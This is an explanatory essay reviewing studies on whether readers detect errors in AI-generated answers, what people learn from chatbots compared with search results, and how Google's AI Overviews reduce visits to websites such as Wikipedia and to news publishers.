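Readers might not need to open links if they could recognise a bad answer by reading it. *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (Łajewska, Balog and colleagues, 2024) reports two online studies from 2023 that tested whether they can. Each participant rated ten answers without knowing which ones the researchers had altered.

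In the first study, some answers contained factual errors. One recommended the Spanish wine region of Penedès for its Malbec, which the region does not produce. Some answers had a missing or invalid source. Participants failed to recognise the errors, and a missing or invalid source did not make them less confident in an answer. In the second study, some answers covered several points of view and others mainly one. An answer about President Nixon's legacy dwelt on the Watergate scandal and barely mentioned his legislation. Participants were better at noticing one-sided answers than factual errors.

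The difference makes sense because people need to know about Spanish wine to spot the Malbec error, but they can see from the text alone that an answer discusses only one side. They were also answering direct questions about balance, which would have prompted them to look for it. But an answer can hide a disagreement without sounding one-sided. Łajewska and colleagues also deliberately made the errors in their study isolated and easy to detect, so people would probably miss even more in ordinary use.

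In a later experiment, reported in *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked people to choose the more trustworthy of two answers. Again, the participants' choices did not always match the answers' objective quality.

People who check an answer don't always use an independent source. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in its Edge browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, but participants didn't feel a need to check the citations. When they did check facts, they often went to the same sources that Copilot had used. This can reveal whether Copilot misreported a page, but not whether the page is wrong, because rereading it adds no independent evidence.

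### Designs that encourage checking

A good design would make readers trust true claims more and false claims less. Highlighting that lowers trust in everything doesn't do this, although it might help readers who trust answers too much. Aral and colleagues recommend linking each important claim to the exact passage that supports it and marking claims on which reputable sources disagree. The links would let readers check a claim by reading a sentence or two instead of a page.

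The most encouraging evidence that citations can help people judge claims comes from chatbots that analyse data. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that open a small window showing the steps and results behind a claim. In one experiment, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. In another, they rated incorrect claims as less accurate with the citations than with no explanation or with the underlying computer code. But the window contained what people needed to judge the claim, whereas a cited web page may be long, hard to understand or wrong.

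*PaperTrail* (2026) tested a similar idea on questions about academic research, using an interface that matches claims to evidence. The 26 participants said they trusted the language model less with this interface, but their reliance on its answers and their confidence did not clearly change. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest change. The interface may also have reassured some participants and alarmed others. Either way, stated trust fell without a clear change in behavior, which is a reason for caution about studies that only ask people how much they trust an answer.

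In their experiment with deliberately wrong AI Overviews, Bink and colleagues tried teaching a third group to check information. This group saw the same kind of Overview beside a chatbot that asked how they would judge a source and suggested strategies such as looking up who runs a website, but would not answer the medical question. In this group, 52.2% answered correctly, compared with 43.2% of those who had only the Overview, but the difference could be due to chance.

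The coaching seems to have replaced some of the checking it was meant to encourage. Almost everyone in the group used the chatbot, for about three minutes on average, and most did so before they searched. Only 42% of them opened any search result, compared with 64% of those who had just the Overview and 85% of those who had just the links. Some participants said the chatbot made them think about what they were reading, but many wanted it to do the research for them, including one who told it, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you".

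## What people learn from answers and from lists

The participant who told the coaching chatbot that it wasn't helping wanted an answer, and a correct answer is enough for many questions, but not all. A search can give people a true belief, an understanding of why it is true, and some skill at finding things out, and they can gain one of these without the others.

### The boiling point and the operation

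Someone who looks up the boiling point of ethanol gains the true belief that it is about 78 °C. If they also learn that a liquid boils when its vapour pressure equals the pressure of the air around it, they understand why, and can work out that ethanol boils at a lower temperature up a mountain. If they learn which reference tables chemists rely on, they will find the next boiling point faster. But most people who ask want the number, and lose little if that is all they get.

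Suppose a man with a bad knee asks whether to have an operation, and the correct answer is that exercise works as well for most patients. He may believe this and still not know what to do. If he understands why exercise works, he can tell whether the reason applies to his own injury and ask his surgeon better questions. He may sensibly leave the medical facts to the surgeon, but only he can judge how much he would mind six weeks on crutches. He will probably face other medical decisions, so it would help him to get better at looking things up.

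One sentence is enough to pass on a belief. Understanding takes an explanation, which an answer engine can provide as well as a web page can. Skill comes mostly from practice, so a ready-made answer seems less likely to impart skill than belief or understanding.

### How people used lists

Any loss has to be measured against how people used results lists, and they rarely looked past the first page. Even people with a research task open few results. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) asked 194 people to look into a debated question, such as whether to ban bottled water, using either a search engine or a chatbot. They had no time limit. Those with the search engine averaged five and a half minutes and 4.2 queries and clicks combined, or between one and three clicks on results.

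Checking was uncommon as well. Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *Learning by Chatting?*, paid people to learn about nutrition for eight days and keep a diary of how they did it. Participants using Google described judging whether a source was credible in 31% of their diary entries, and checking something against another source in 19%. People don't write down everything they do, but these participants were interested in the subject and knew that researchers would read their diaries, so someone searching at home probably checks less.

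Readers also show position bias, a tendency to choose results because they are near the top. Wang and Liu (2024), in *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search*, had 1,321 people make three searches each on topics such as whether zoos should exist. Rearranging the top six of ten results changed how many results people clicked and how far down the page they went. Most of the change in people's attitudes came with the first search. Participants had to open at least three results per search, so we can't tell from this experiment how many they would have opened by choice. Whether order alone changes minds is also less clear, since an earlier experiment that Wang and Liu cite found no difference in attitude change between rankings.

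The typical reader of a list types a query or two, opens a couple of pages near the top, and seldom checks them. Few readers ever compared nine sources, so those who did are a poor baseline for judging answer engines.

### When searching makes a false story more believable

Teachers and fact-checkers often advise people to search for a doubtful story before believing it. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested this advice in five experiments with popular news articles from mainstream and low-quality sites. Professional fact-checkers judged each article. Participants rated articles as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine, with or without searching online first.

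| Experiment | Change in share who rated false stories true | Change in share who rated true stories true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Separate groups, new stories | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2. Same people before and after searching, new stories | +7.1 | +2.1 (may be chance) |
| 3. As in 2, three to six months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. As in 2, new stories about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (may be chance) |
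| 5. Separate groups, Google search required | +10.7 | +15.0 |

Searching made people more likely to believe false stories in every experiment, and true stories in most. Belief in true stories rose more in the experiments with separate groups, but belief in false stories rose more in the other three, so searching did not reliably help people tell them apart. In the second experiment, 17.6% of those who had correctly rejected a false story accepted it after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had believed a false story decided it was false.

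Aslett and colleagues propose that the cause is a data void, a subject on which a search engine has little reliable material to return. Low-quality publishers use distinctive phrases and copy one another's stories, while fact-checks come late or never. A reader who searches for such a phrase finds several sites that seem to confirm the story. This is again the problem of copied agreement, here among search results that look like separate sources.

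In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded what people saw. Of those searching about a false story, 38% got at least one unreliable news site in the top ten results, compared with 15% of those searching about a true one. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches containing that phrase returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, while searches for "famine" without "engineered" never did. Searching raised belief in false stories among people who saw a lot of unreliable news, but had no detectable effect among those who saw only very reliable sites. Aslett and colleagues warn that this comparison doesn't prove the unreliable results raised belief, because people who got them may have differed in other ways. For instance, people with weaker digital skills were more likely to paste in the article's headline or web address.

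Pasted queries returned an unreliable site 77% of the time, compared with 21% for other queries. But only about 9% of queries were pasted, so by these figures roughly three quarters of the searches that returned an unreliable site came from people who had put the question in their own words.

Searching doesn't always backfire. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after an internet search than before it, and the average score for the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They already found the videos fairly unconvincing before searching, and their searches may have turned up better pages.

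None of these experiments involved an answer engine. One that draws on the same index could fall into the same void and restate the false story in fluent prose, with the dubious sites named only in the links. It might also avoid the void, because its extra searches needn't repeat the headline's wording. Either way, the results list was a weaker defence against false stories than its advocates tend to assume.

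### What people end up believing

People have learned plain facts about as well from chatbots as from search engines. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of 1,147 people run for the UK government's AI Security Institute. Participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19, researched two of the four topics with a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and then rated the statements again.

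Research made people believe true statements more and false ones less, by almost the same amount with either tool. In the statistical model, the gain from researching a topic was 0.26, and using a chatbot changed it by 0.02. The 95% interval for that difference ran from −0.09 to 0.13, so the gain with a chatbot could have been anywhere from a third smaller to half again as large. The researchers treat this as practical equivalence because the interval covers the whole range they had defined as negligible, but the usual rule requires the interval to fit inside that range. The trial is good evidence against a large difference but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

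The chatbot group spent 17.9 minutes on the two topics, and the search group spent 19.8. In a second trial of 1,711 people, instructions that made GPT-4o persuasive or flattering did not detectably change the result. The researchers note that they did not test the newest chatbots, which can search the web.

Taylor and Richey got similar results in the United States in *AI chatbots and political learning*. In two nationally representative experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety, people who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help and about as much as people who used Google. The ChatGPT users also better understood what they had read.

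These studies used subjects on which the chatbots were mostly right. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) included a question that the model tended to get wrong. The researchers asked 90 people to choose cars for a delivery business by working out which car in each pair had more cargo space for its length. About half had a page of links, and the rest had a tool built on GPT-3.5.

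| | Links | GPT-3.5 tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Correct on four routine choices | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the choice where the model tended to err | 93% | 47% |

For the last pair of cars, the model often gave one car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made a large car look tiny. Thirty people asked the tool only one question about that pair. The twenty-three who got a wrong answer all chose the wrong car, and the seven who got a right answer all chose correctly. Nobody who saw the odd figure asked about it again. The groups using the two tools rated them equally reliable.

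If one question in ten were as hard for the model as that one, people using the tool would be right about 90% of the time, compared with about 92% for people using links, and would still take half as long. Many shoppers would accept that trade-off, but for the man with the bad knee, whether his own question is one of the hard ones matters more than the average.

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-3.5, so this mistake is now much less likely. Readers' behaviour may not have changed as much, judging by the 2026 experiment with deliberately wrong AI Overviews.

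In a second experiment, with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues found that it helped to mark in red any figure to which the model had given a probability of 50% or less. On the hard question, 53% to 58% of people who saw this warning chose correctly, compared with 26% of those who didn't, mostly because they asked again. Unlike the highlighting in Li and Aral's experiment, the red marking fell on the errors. But the experimenters had chosen a question on which the model was both wrong and unsure, and highlighting can't help with errors that a model makes confidently.

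### How well they understand it

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence for a loss of understanding. In seven experiments with a total of 10,462 participants, people who learned about a topic from a language model's summary developed shallower knowledge than people who used ordinary web search. Melumad and Yun attribute this to the format. People with a list have to find and combine sources themselves, which deepens what they learn, while a summary does that work for them. They predicted the same effect even when both groups saw the same core facts, so their explanation doesn't depend on the model being less accurate.

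Some of the evidence is participants' own reports of how much they learned, which may be unreliable. But participants also wrote advice on their topic, and infoDOCKET (2025), a library news site, reports that 1,501 evaluators who didn't know where the advice came from rated advice based on summaries as less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

Good advice is a sign of understanding, but it also takes effort to write, and people who have spent longer on a topic may care more about the advice they write. According to PsyPost, the participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. The man with the bad knee has a strong reason to think hard about a summary, so the gap might be smaller for him.

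Researchers ran several related experiments with newer models in 2026, with mixed results. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen expected the group using their chatbot, which ran on GPT-5 mini, to learn less than the group using search. Participants listed arguments for and against their topic before and after researching it. The chatbot group added 2.77 arguments on average and the search group 2.58. The two groups' explanations of their own positions also scored almost the same for coherence and for considering more than one perspective, at 2.82 and 2.85 out of 4. Chatbots usually save time, but the chatbot group took eight minutes and the search group five and a half.

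The study was too small to rule out a modest loss. Judging by its standard errors, the true difference could have put the chatbot group up to 0.4 arguments behind. It also used topics such as school uniforms, on which most people already know the main arguments. People with strong opinions added fewer arguments and reasoned less well with either tool, which suggests that the strength of their opinions mattered more than which tool they used.

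The diary study by Mittal and colleagues ran longer, and its results weakly favored Google instead. One group learned about nutrition with ChatGPT and the other with Google, with AI Overviews switched off. On a test at the end, the ChatGPT group averaged 11.62 and the Google group 12.86. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in seven. Only 14 of the 40 people assigned to ChatGPT and 21 of the 40 assigned to Google completed the study, so the groups that took the test may no longer have been comparable.

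One question asked participants to interpret a nutrition label. Before the study, 64% of the ChatGPT group and 62% of the Google group answered correctly; afterwards, 57% and 95% did. ChatGPT users complained in their diaries that they had seen no real labels, whereas a web search easily turns up pictures of them. The study was small and tested several questions separately, so this result could be due to chance, but the lack of real labels is a plausible explanation.

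The groups also asked for different things. A third of the ChatGPT entries described starting with a narrow or personal question, compared with 4% of the Google entries. When one participant asked how much of each nutrient makes a balanced meal, ChatGPT supplied a meal plan and offered a grocery list. A Google user with a similar question found a dietitian's blog that gave the recommended proportions. A meal plan is a good answer for someone who wants dinner, but it teaches less about how to plan the next meal.

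### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict comes from measuring different outcomes. The trials that found no difference in knowledge asked people whether statements were true. Melumad and Yun measured what people could do with their knowledge afterwards, as did the nutrition-label question. People who read an answer could do as well as people who read a list on the first kind of test but worse on the second. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yu and Karatoprak Ersen also asked people to reason in their own words and found no gap.

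The task probably explains some of the rest. Listing arguments about school uniforms is close to what a chatbot writes when asked about them. Learning to read a label takes examples, and exploring an unfamiliar field takes some idea of what it contains. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026) tested exploration with a catalogue of several thousand live events. People who could only chat did worse than people who had filters, with or without chat. The loss came mainly from those who were browsing, and much less from those who wanted a particular artist or team. They searched too narrowly and often asked for kinds of event that the catalogue didn't contain. Their narrow questions resemble those in the nutrition diaries, although searching a catalogue differs from searching the web.

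The model's accuracy explains the result with the cars, where how well people did depended on what the tool told them, but it explains much less about depth. Allu and Kagan found the same disadvantage with GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, as we would expect if the problem is what people think to ask.

### Whether answers trade understanding for correctness

In these experiments, people using a chatbot were about as likely to be right as people using search, and much less likely when the model was wrong. They most often gained time. A common argument against answer engines is that readers are right more often but know less about why. The claim about being right more often is the weaker part of that argument. If readers do lose some understanding, they usually save time in exchange.

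The second half depends on the claim that people understand more when they find and compare sources themselves. Melumad and Yun's experiments support it, and Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, offer some indirect support. They gave 96 vocational students a problem about the rules for returning goods bought online, and then a similar case. Students who looked longer at evidence about sources, and who tried to cross-check claims, scored higher on the second case, after allowing for which tools they had. But abler students may also be more likely to check, which could explain their higher scores.

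The argument also holds only if people would have done this work with a list. The experiments can't show that they would, because participants were paid to research a topic, and Mittal and colleagues required at least ten minutes a day. Someone who would have read one extract and closed the page skips hardly any of the work by reading an AI Overview instead, and there is little understanding to lose when looking up a fact such as the boiling point of ethanol. People lose more when they would have read several pages, most likely about something that matters to them, such as an operation.

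The fear that people will lose the skill of finding things out has the least evidence behind it. The longest of these experiments lasted eight days. *The calculator analogy* reports that there are no longitudinal studies yet of how language models affect learning, and that four large reviews of classroom research in 2025 found generally positive effects on achievement. Those results may not apply to searches at home, where there is no teacher. It is also uncertain how much of this skill people have to lose, since searching led many people in Aslett and colleagues' experiments to believe a false story.

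People can also use both formats. Ma and colleagues gave a third of their students ChatGPT, running GPT-5.3, a third the Bing search engine without generated answers, and a third both. On a second, new case, the average scores were 77.0 with ChatGPT alone, 81.7 with Bing alone and 87.0 with both. The difference between ChatGPT and Bing was not statistically significant, but the group with both tools did better than either and finished about two minutes sooner than the Bing group. The students kept their tools for this case, so the scores measure how well they worked with the tools, not how well they could have worked without them. All three groups also had instructions to check what they read, and 78% of the students with both tools tried to confirm a claim in a second source. Someone who reads an AI Overview at home has both formats on one page but no instructions to check.

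## Fewer visits to the sources

When a reader stops at an AI Overview, they can miss whatever else was on the source page, and the website can lose a visit that might have brought advertising income, a subscriber or a new contributor.

Skipping a source can harm the reader, the site, or both. Someone who wants the boiling point of ethanol misses nothing by skipping the chemistry site, but the site still loses the visit. The man with the bad knee may miss a great deal, for instance that the trials excluded people with his injury. If Google paid the medical site for its text, the site would recover some income, but he would know no more.

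A zero-click search, in which the user opens none of the results, is a success if the user found the answer on the results page. But the count also includes people who gave up and people who typed a better query a moment later. In the experiment described next, half of all searches ended without a visit to an outside site even when people saw no Overviews.

### An experiment that hid the Overviews

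The best evidence on lost visits comes from an experiment by Agarwal and Sen. Its 1,065 participants installed a Chrome extension that recorded their searches for two weeks and could change what Google showed them. The researchers randomly assigned 396 people to Google as usual, 374 to Google without AI Overviews, and 295 to AI Mode. When the extension removed an Overview, it moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of people in the first two groups said they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

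The extension also recorded when Google would have shown an Overview, so the researchers could compare the same kind of search with and without one. The first two groups made 70,132 searches.

| | Google as usual | Overviews hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Clicks to outside sites, per search** | | |
| Searches that triggered an Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| – Overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
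| – Overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Searches that triggered none | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| **Searches with no click to an outside site** | | |
| Searches that triggered an Overview | 72% | 54% |
| Searches that triggered none | 50% | 47% |

Overviews cut clicks from 0.61 to 0.38 per search, a fall of 38%. Hiding them raised clicks by about 60%, because the same 0.23 clicks is a larger share of 0.38 than of 0.61. The two percentages are easy to confuse, especially for Overviews at the top of the page. Hiding those raised clicks by 88%, which means that showing them cut clicks by 47%.

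The share of affected searches without a click rose by a third, from 54% to 72%. In a June 2026 revision, which used 68,089 searches, Agarwal and Sen estimated that clicks fell by 39.8% and zero-click searches rose by 34.5%.

The Overviews almost certainly caused the difference. Clicks barely differed between the groups on searches where there was no Overview for the extension to hide. The researchers also switched the groups after the first two weeks. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*, clicks then fell among people who began to see Overviews and rose among those who stopped seeing them.

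Because Overviews appeared on only about 42% of searches, the loss across all searches was roughly 15%. Participants searched about as often with Overviews as without, so extra searches did not make up for the lost clicks. There was no detectable change in clicks on advertisements, but participants clicked on so few that the experiment could have missed a small effect.

More than 80% of Overviews appeared at the top of the page, and these accounted for almost all of the lost clicks. The first ordinary result lost the most, getting about half as many clicks as it did when the extension hid the Overview. The link with position doesn't prove that moving an Overview down would restore the clicks, because Google chooses the position and may put Overviews lower on searches where people were going to click anyway.

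The losses were also concentrated in searches for information, which made up 71% of the total in the revised analysis. People looking for a particular website or trying to buy something showed no clear change, though there were fewer of those searches. The effect appeared larger among people over 37 and those comfortable with AI tools. Both differences were barely statistically significant, and Agarwal and Sen tested five such characteristics, so either could be due to chance.

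An Overview takes up more of the screen on a phone, so the effect could well be larger there than on the desktop computers in the experiment.

### Whether the lost visits mattered

Google says the clicks people still make are better. Liz Reid, who leads its search business, has argued that Overviews mainly remove "bounce clicks", where someone opens a page and leaves at once. Agarwal and Sen tested this in their June revision. In both groups, about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds without further activity, and about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab led back to the results page. Time spent on the sites didn't detectably differ either.

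If Overviews had mainly removed poor visits, hiding Overviews should have lowered the average quality of visits. In the revised figures, people made 37 clicks per 100 affected searches with Overviews and 62 without. If the 25 extra visits had been twice as likely as the others to end within ten seconds, the share of visits that short would have risen from 18% to about 25%. The share hardly changed, which is good evidence against Google's explanation. Search Engine Journal notes that Google has released no data to support it.

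If 18% of the 25 visits lost per 100 affected searches would have been very short, about 20 would have lasted long enough for someone to read part of a page. The experiment can't show how many of those readers would have found something the Overview left out.

At the end of the study, the two groups gave nearly identical ratings, all around 4 out of 5, for their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. Agarwal and Sen conclude that Overviews divert traffic "without delivering measurable improvements in user experience".

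The ratings are evidence against a benefit large enough that people would miss it. A smaller benefit, such as saving 20 seconds on a search, would be worth something even if nobody remembered it two weeks later. A survey like this could easily fail to detect it, because people were rating Google as a whole after years of using it, and hiding Overviews affected fewer than half of their searches.

Equal satisfaction is even weaker evidence of equal knowledge. Someone who believes a wrong answer is usually as content as someone who believes a right one. In the car experiment, participants rated the tool as reliable as a page of links, even though it misled many of them. Agarwal and Sen did not test what their participants had learned, so one group may have been better informed than the other without either noticing.

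The AI Mode results are weaker evidence, because so many people dropped out of that group that those who stayed were no longer comparable with the other groups. People in the AI Mode group averaged 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for Google as usual across all searches, even though the researchers raised the AI Mode figure by counting a whole conversation as one search. Those who stayed rated their satisfaction with AI Mode at about 3 out of 5, and those who left probably liked it less. But participants had to use it for every search, including searches for a website whose name they already knew, so the low ratings are little evidence of how people feel when they choose AI Mode for a long question.

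### What browsing data can add

Before this experiment, the best-known figures came from the Pew Research Center (2025), which analysed the browsing of 900 US adults. People clicked a link to another website on 8% of searches with an Overview and 15% of those without. They were also more likely to end their browsing session after seeing an Overview, and they clicked a source inside it on only 1% of the searches that had one. Agarwal and Sen similarly report that links inside Overviews accounted for about 8% of all clicks in their data.

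Pew's comparison can't show that Overviews caused the difference, because Google decides which searches get one. If Google shows Overviews mostly for questions that a short paragraph can answer, people might have clicked on fewer results for those searches anyway. Google also objected to the study, citing "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

Agarwal and Sen's data suggest that this problem may be smaller than it sounds. Among people using Google as usual, searches with an Overview got 40% fewer clicks than searches without one. This is the kind of comparison Pew made. The experiment's estimate of the causal effect was a 38% reduction, so the simple comparison would have been nearly right in that sample, though nobody could have known that without the experiment.

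The studies differ much more on the overall level of clicking. With Overviews hidden, 46% of the affected searches in the experiment led to at least one outside site, about three times Pew's 15%. The studies may have counted searches differently, and Agarwal and Sen included only desktop computers. The relative fall in clicking is therefore better established than the share of all searches that end without a click.

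### Wikipedia's missing readers

Wikipedia is a good place to look for lost visits because it publishes detailed traffic data and answer engines cite it often. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared search-engine visits to English articles with those to the same articles in German and French, before and after Google launched Overviews for all US users in May 2024.

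The study compared the change in visits to English articles with the change in visits to the same articles in another language. Suppose search visits to an English article fell from 1,000 a month to 900, while visits to the German version fell from 100 to 95. The English article kept 90% of its visits and the German one 95%, so the English article lost about 5% relative to the German one. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced both versions equally, such as fading interest in the subject.

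Across about half a million articles in each comparison, search visits to English Wikipedia fell by 5.45% relative to the German edition and 4.82% relative to the French. That comes to about 100 million fewer visits a month, not counting any further pages those visitors would have reached by following links within Wikipedia.

The 5% figure is compatible with the experiment's 38% because many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States, and Overviews appeared on only some searches. If 40% of English Wikipedia's search visits came from Americans, and a third of those began with a search that triggered an Overview, losing 38% of the visits from those searches would reduce total search visits by about 5%.

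The method assumes that English search traffic would otherwise have changed in step with German and French. That assumption could fail if ChatGPT use rose faster among English speakers. By the researchers' own test, a disturbance to this pattern after the launch would make the German result inconclusive if it were larger than about 40% of the biggest one before the launch. For French, the threshold was 35%. The estimate also depends on the language chosen for comparison. Against Japanese, the fall was 16.5%, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan give this less weight because the readership differs more and the period was shorter. Some reports still quote a fall of 15%, which comes from a February version of the paper that counted all page views and compared English with Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*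 that Google disputes the use of referral data.

Wikipedia's total readership has fallen too. The Pew Research Center reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that human page views fell roughly 8% in 2025 compared with the same months of 2024. The foundation attributed the drop to generative AI and search summaries. In its draft plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) calls the decline in page views and visits from Google "a structural shift".

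An essay in The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, gives reasons to doubt that AI is the main cause of the fall in visits. It cites an outside estimate that visits fell by 23% between 2022 and 2025, and argues that younger people increasingly scroll through fragments on their phones instead of searching. That period begins more than a year before Overviews launched, so Overviews can't explain the whole fall.

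### From fewer visits to worse answers

Answer engines need pages to draw on, and many of those pages exist because people visit them. Critics fear that if answers take away the visits, people will write fewer good pages and the answers will get worse.

Answer engines need web pages, especially for anything recent. A model can repeat the boiling point of ethanol from its training, but someone has to attend last night's council meeting before an engine can report what happened there. Yet the experiment shows that Overviews reduce visits to web pages.

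Some sources depend on visits more than others. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a site funded by advertising earns roughly $9 to $31 per thousand page views. At those rates, such a site would lose about $0.9 million to $3.1 million a month if it lost as many visits as Wikipedia did. Xu and colleagues mention the music site Stereogum, which blamed Overviews for a 70% drop in its advertising revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D, which closed after its traffic fell by 90%. These cases show how vulnerable a small publisher can be, but changes in Google's ranking or in readers' habits could have contributed. Clinical guidelines and official statistics depend much less on visits because governments and professional bodies fund them.

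Wikipedia carries no advertisements, but some of its readers become editors or donors. The Wikimedia Foundation warned that fewer visits could mean fewer of both, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite earlier research suggesting that a larger audience encourages people to write and maintain articles. They did not test whether the lost visits reduced editing.

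*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) found that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's launch. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) also found a decline on Stack Overflow but none in programming communities on Reddit, which suggests that people stay where they value the company as well as the answers. *Wikipedia contributions in the wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that editing and reading fell more for new, popular articles whose content ChatGPT could reproduce than for others.

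This evidence supports a slightly different argument from the critics'. Programmers posted fewer questions because they could ask a chatbot, not because Stack Overflow had lost visitors from Google. The evidence still shows that chatbot answers can shrink the public record they draw on. A question put to a chatbot leaves no page for other people to find or correct. Some of the missing questions had probably been asked many times before, so a 25% fall in activity need not mean a 25% loss of useful knowledge.

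None of these studies measured whether having fewer pages leads to worse answers. Any decline could take years to appear, because old pages remain available and many facts don't change. It would probably appear first in subjects that need constant reporting but earn little, such as local news and independent product tests. On those subjects, an engine would have to rely more on press releases and sellers' pages. Readers might not notice, because the model rewrites all sources to sound alike.

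Publishers also accused Google News of taking their readers, but when it closed in Spain in 2014, visits to Spanish news sites fell. That gives some reason to doubt a simple spiral, but it is a poor guide to what Overviews will do. As Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan point out, Google News mainly helped people find articles, whereas an Overview can satisfy them before they reach one.

Google maintains that the web is doing well and says its AI search features send billions of clicks a week to websites. TechWyse's *Google Claims AI Search Features Send Billions of Weekly Clicks* notes that site owners could not check this figure against their own data. Even if the figure is right, Google handles so many searches that it could send that many clicks and still send far fewer than it would without Overviews.

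### Blocking and opting out

Website owners can tell AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect pages, to stay away. This seems to have backfired for news publishers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) used estimates from three measurement companies and found that publishers who blocked these crawlers lost traffic overall. Before May 2024, the decline was mainly in direct visits, while visits from search stayed fairly stable. One possible explanation is that people who see a newspaper's name in a chatbot's answer later go directly to its site. If so, being used as a source also advertises the newspaper, though this evidence mostly predates AI Overviews.

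Google's AI Overviews use pages collected for ordinary search, so publishers can't leave them just by blocking an AI crawler. Publishers complained that they had no practical way to refuse Overviews without giving up ordinary search too. Stan (2026) reports in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* that on 3 June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let publishers opt out of AI features without losing their place in the search results. Google made the control available worldwide on 31 August.

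Few publishers seem eager to use Google's AI opt-out. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*, explains that a site has to leave AI Overviews, AI Mode and related features together or stay in all of them. Controls for individual pages are due by March 2027. Publishers also didn't know how many visits the AI features sent them, because Google's reports, introduced in June, counted only how often their pages appeared. "Everyone is holding off," said the head of one publishing company. Some may be unable to opt out because new deals with Google prevent it, according to Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*.

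Google had until 3 December to give UK publishers click data. On 1 December, *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google's tool for site owners had begun to show clicks from both features. A publisher can now see the visits it gets from an Overview, but not the visits it would have had without the Overview.

In December 2025, the European Commission opened a formal antitrust investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI. It has since asked publishers whether Google's new opt-out is useful to them, with replies due by 28 August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*). Their answers may affect whether the Commission accepts the opt-out as sufficient.

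Agarwal and Sen doubt that opting out would bring many visits back. If one health site withdraws, Google can still write the Overview from other sites and place it above the results. The site would lose its link in the Overview, and readers would still have little reason to scroll down to its page. It would regain its visits only if so many sites left that Google stopped showing an Overview for that question.

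Readers could also lose if the most careful publishers opt out and the rest stay, because Overviews will then draw on weaker pages and nothing will show readers which publishers are missing. More prominent links would help both readers and publishers, if people opened them. Paying publishers would help keep good pages in existence, but readers who never open those pages would still see only what the model included.

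## Influence over belief in a few models

When readers stop opening pages, more of what they believe depends on the systems that write the answers. Influence over belief is concentrated when a single decision or mistake can change what a large share of people believe.

### Owners, errors and wordings

One of critics' concerns about concentration among answer engines is ownership. If a few companies run the engines that most people use, any of them could slant its answers, either by its own choice or because a government asked it to. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) compares this with the age of newspapers and television, when a few institutions decided which subjects the public thought about. The web spread that authority among search engines, recommendation systems and users' own posts, but a few language models could concentrate it again.

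Another worry is correlated error, where models with different owners make the same mistakes. The last is that a great many people read the same wording, and so believe the same thing, give the same reason for it and overlook the same exception.

Any of these can happen without the other two. Google alone runs AI Overviews, but when auditors repeated trending queries on different days, the wording was almost never the same. A hundred small companies could each train a model on the same web pages, and all hundred models could repeat one myth about back pain in different words. Engines with different owners and weaknesses could all quote the first sentence of the same Wikipedia article.

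The distinction matters for remedies. If Google were broken up, ownership would be divided, but the successor companies could all repeat the same myth. Varying answers more between readers would make the wording less uniform, but the same company would still decide what the answers contained.

### When each person gains and the group loses

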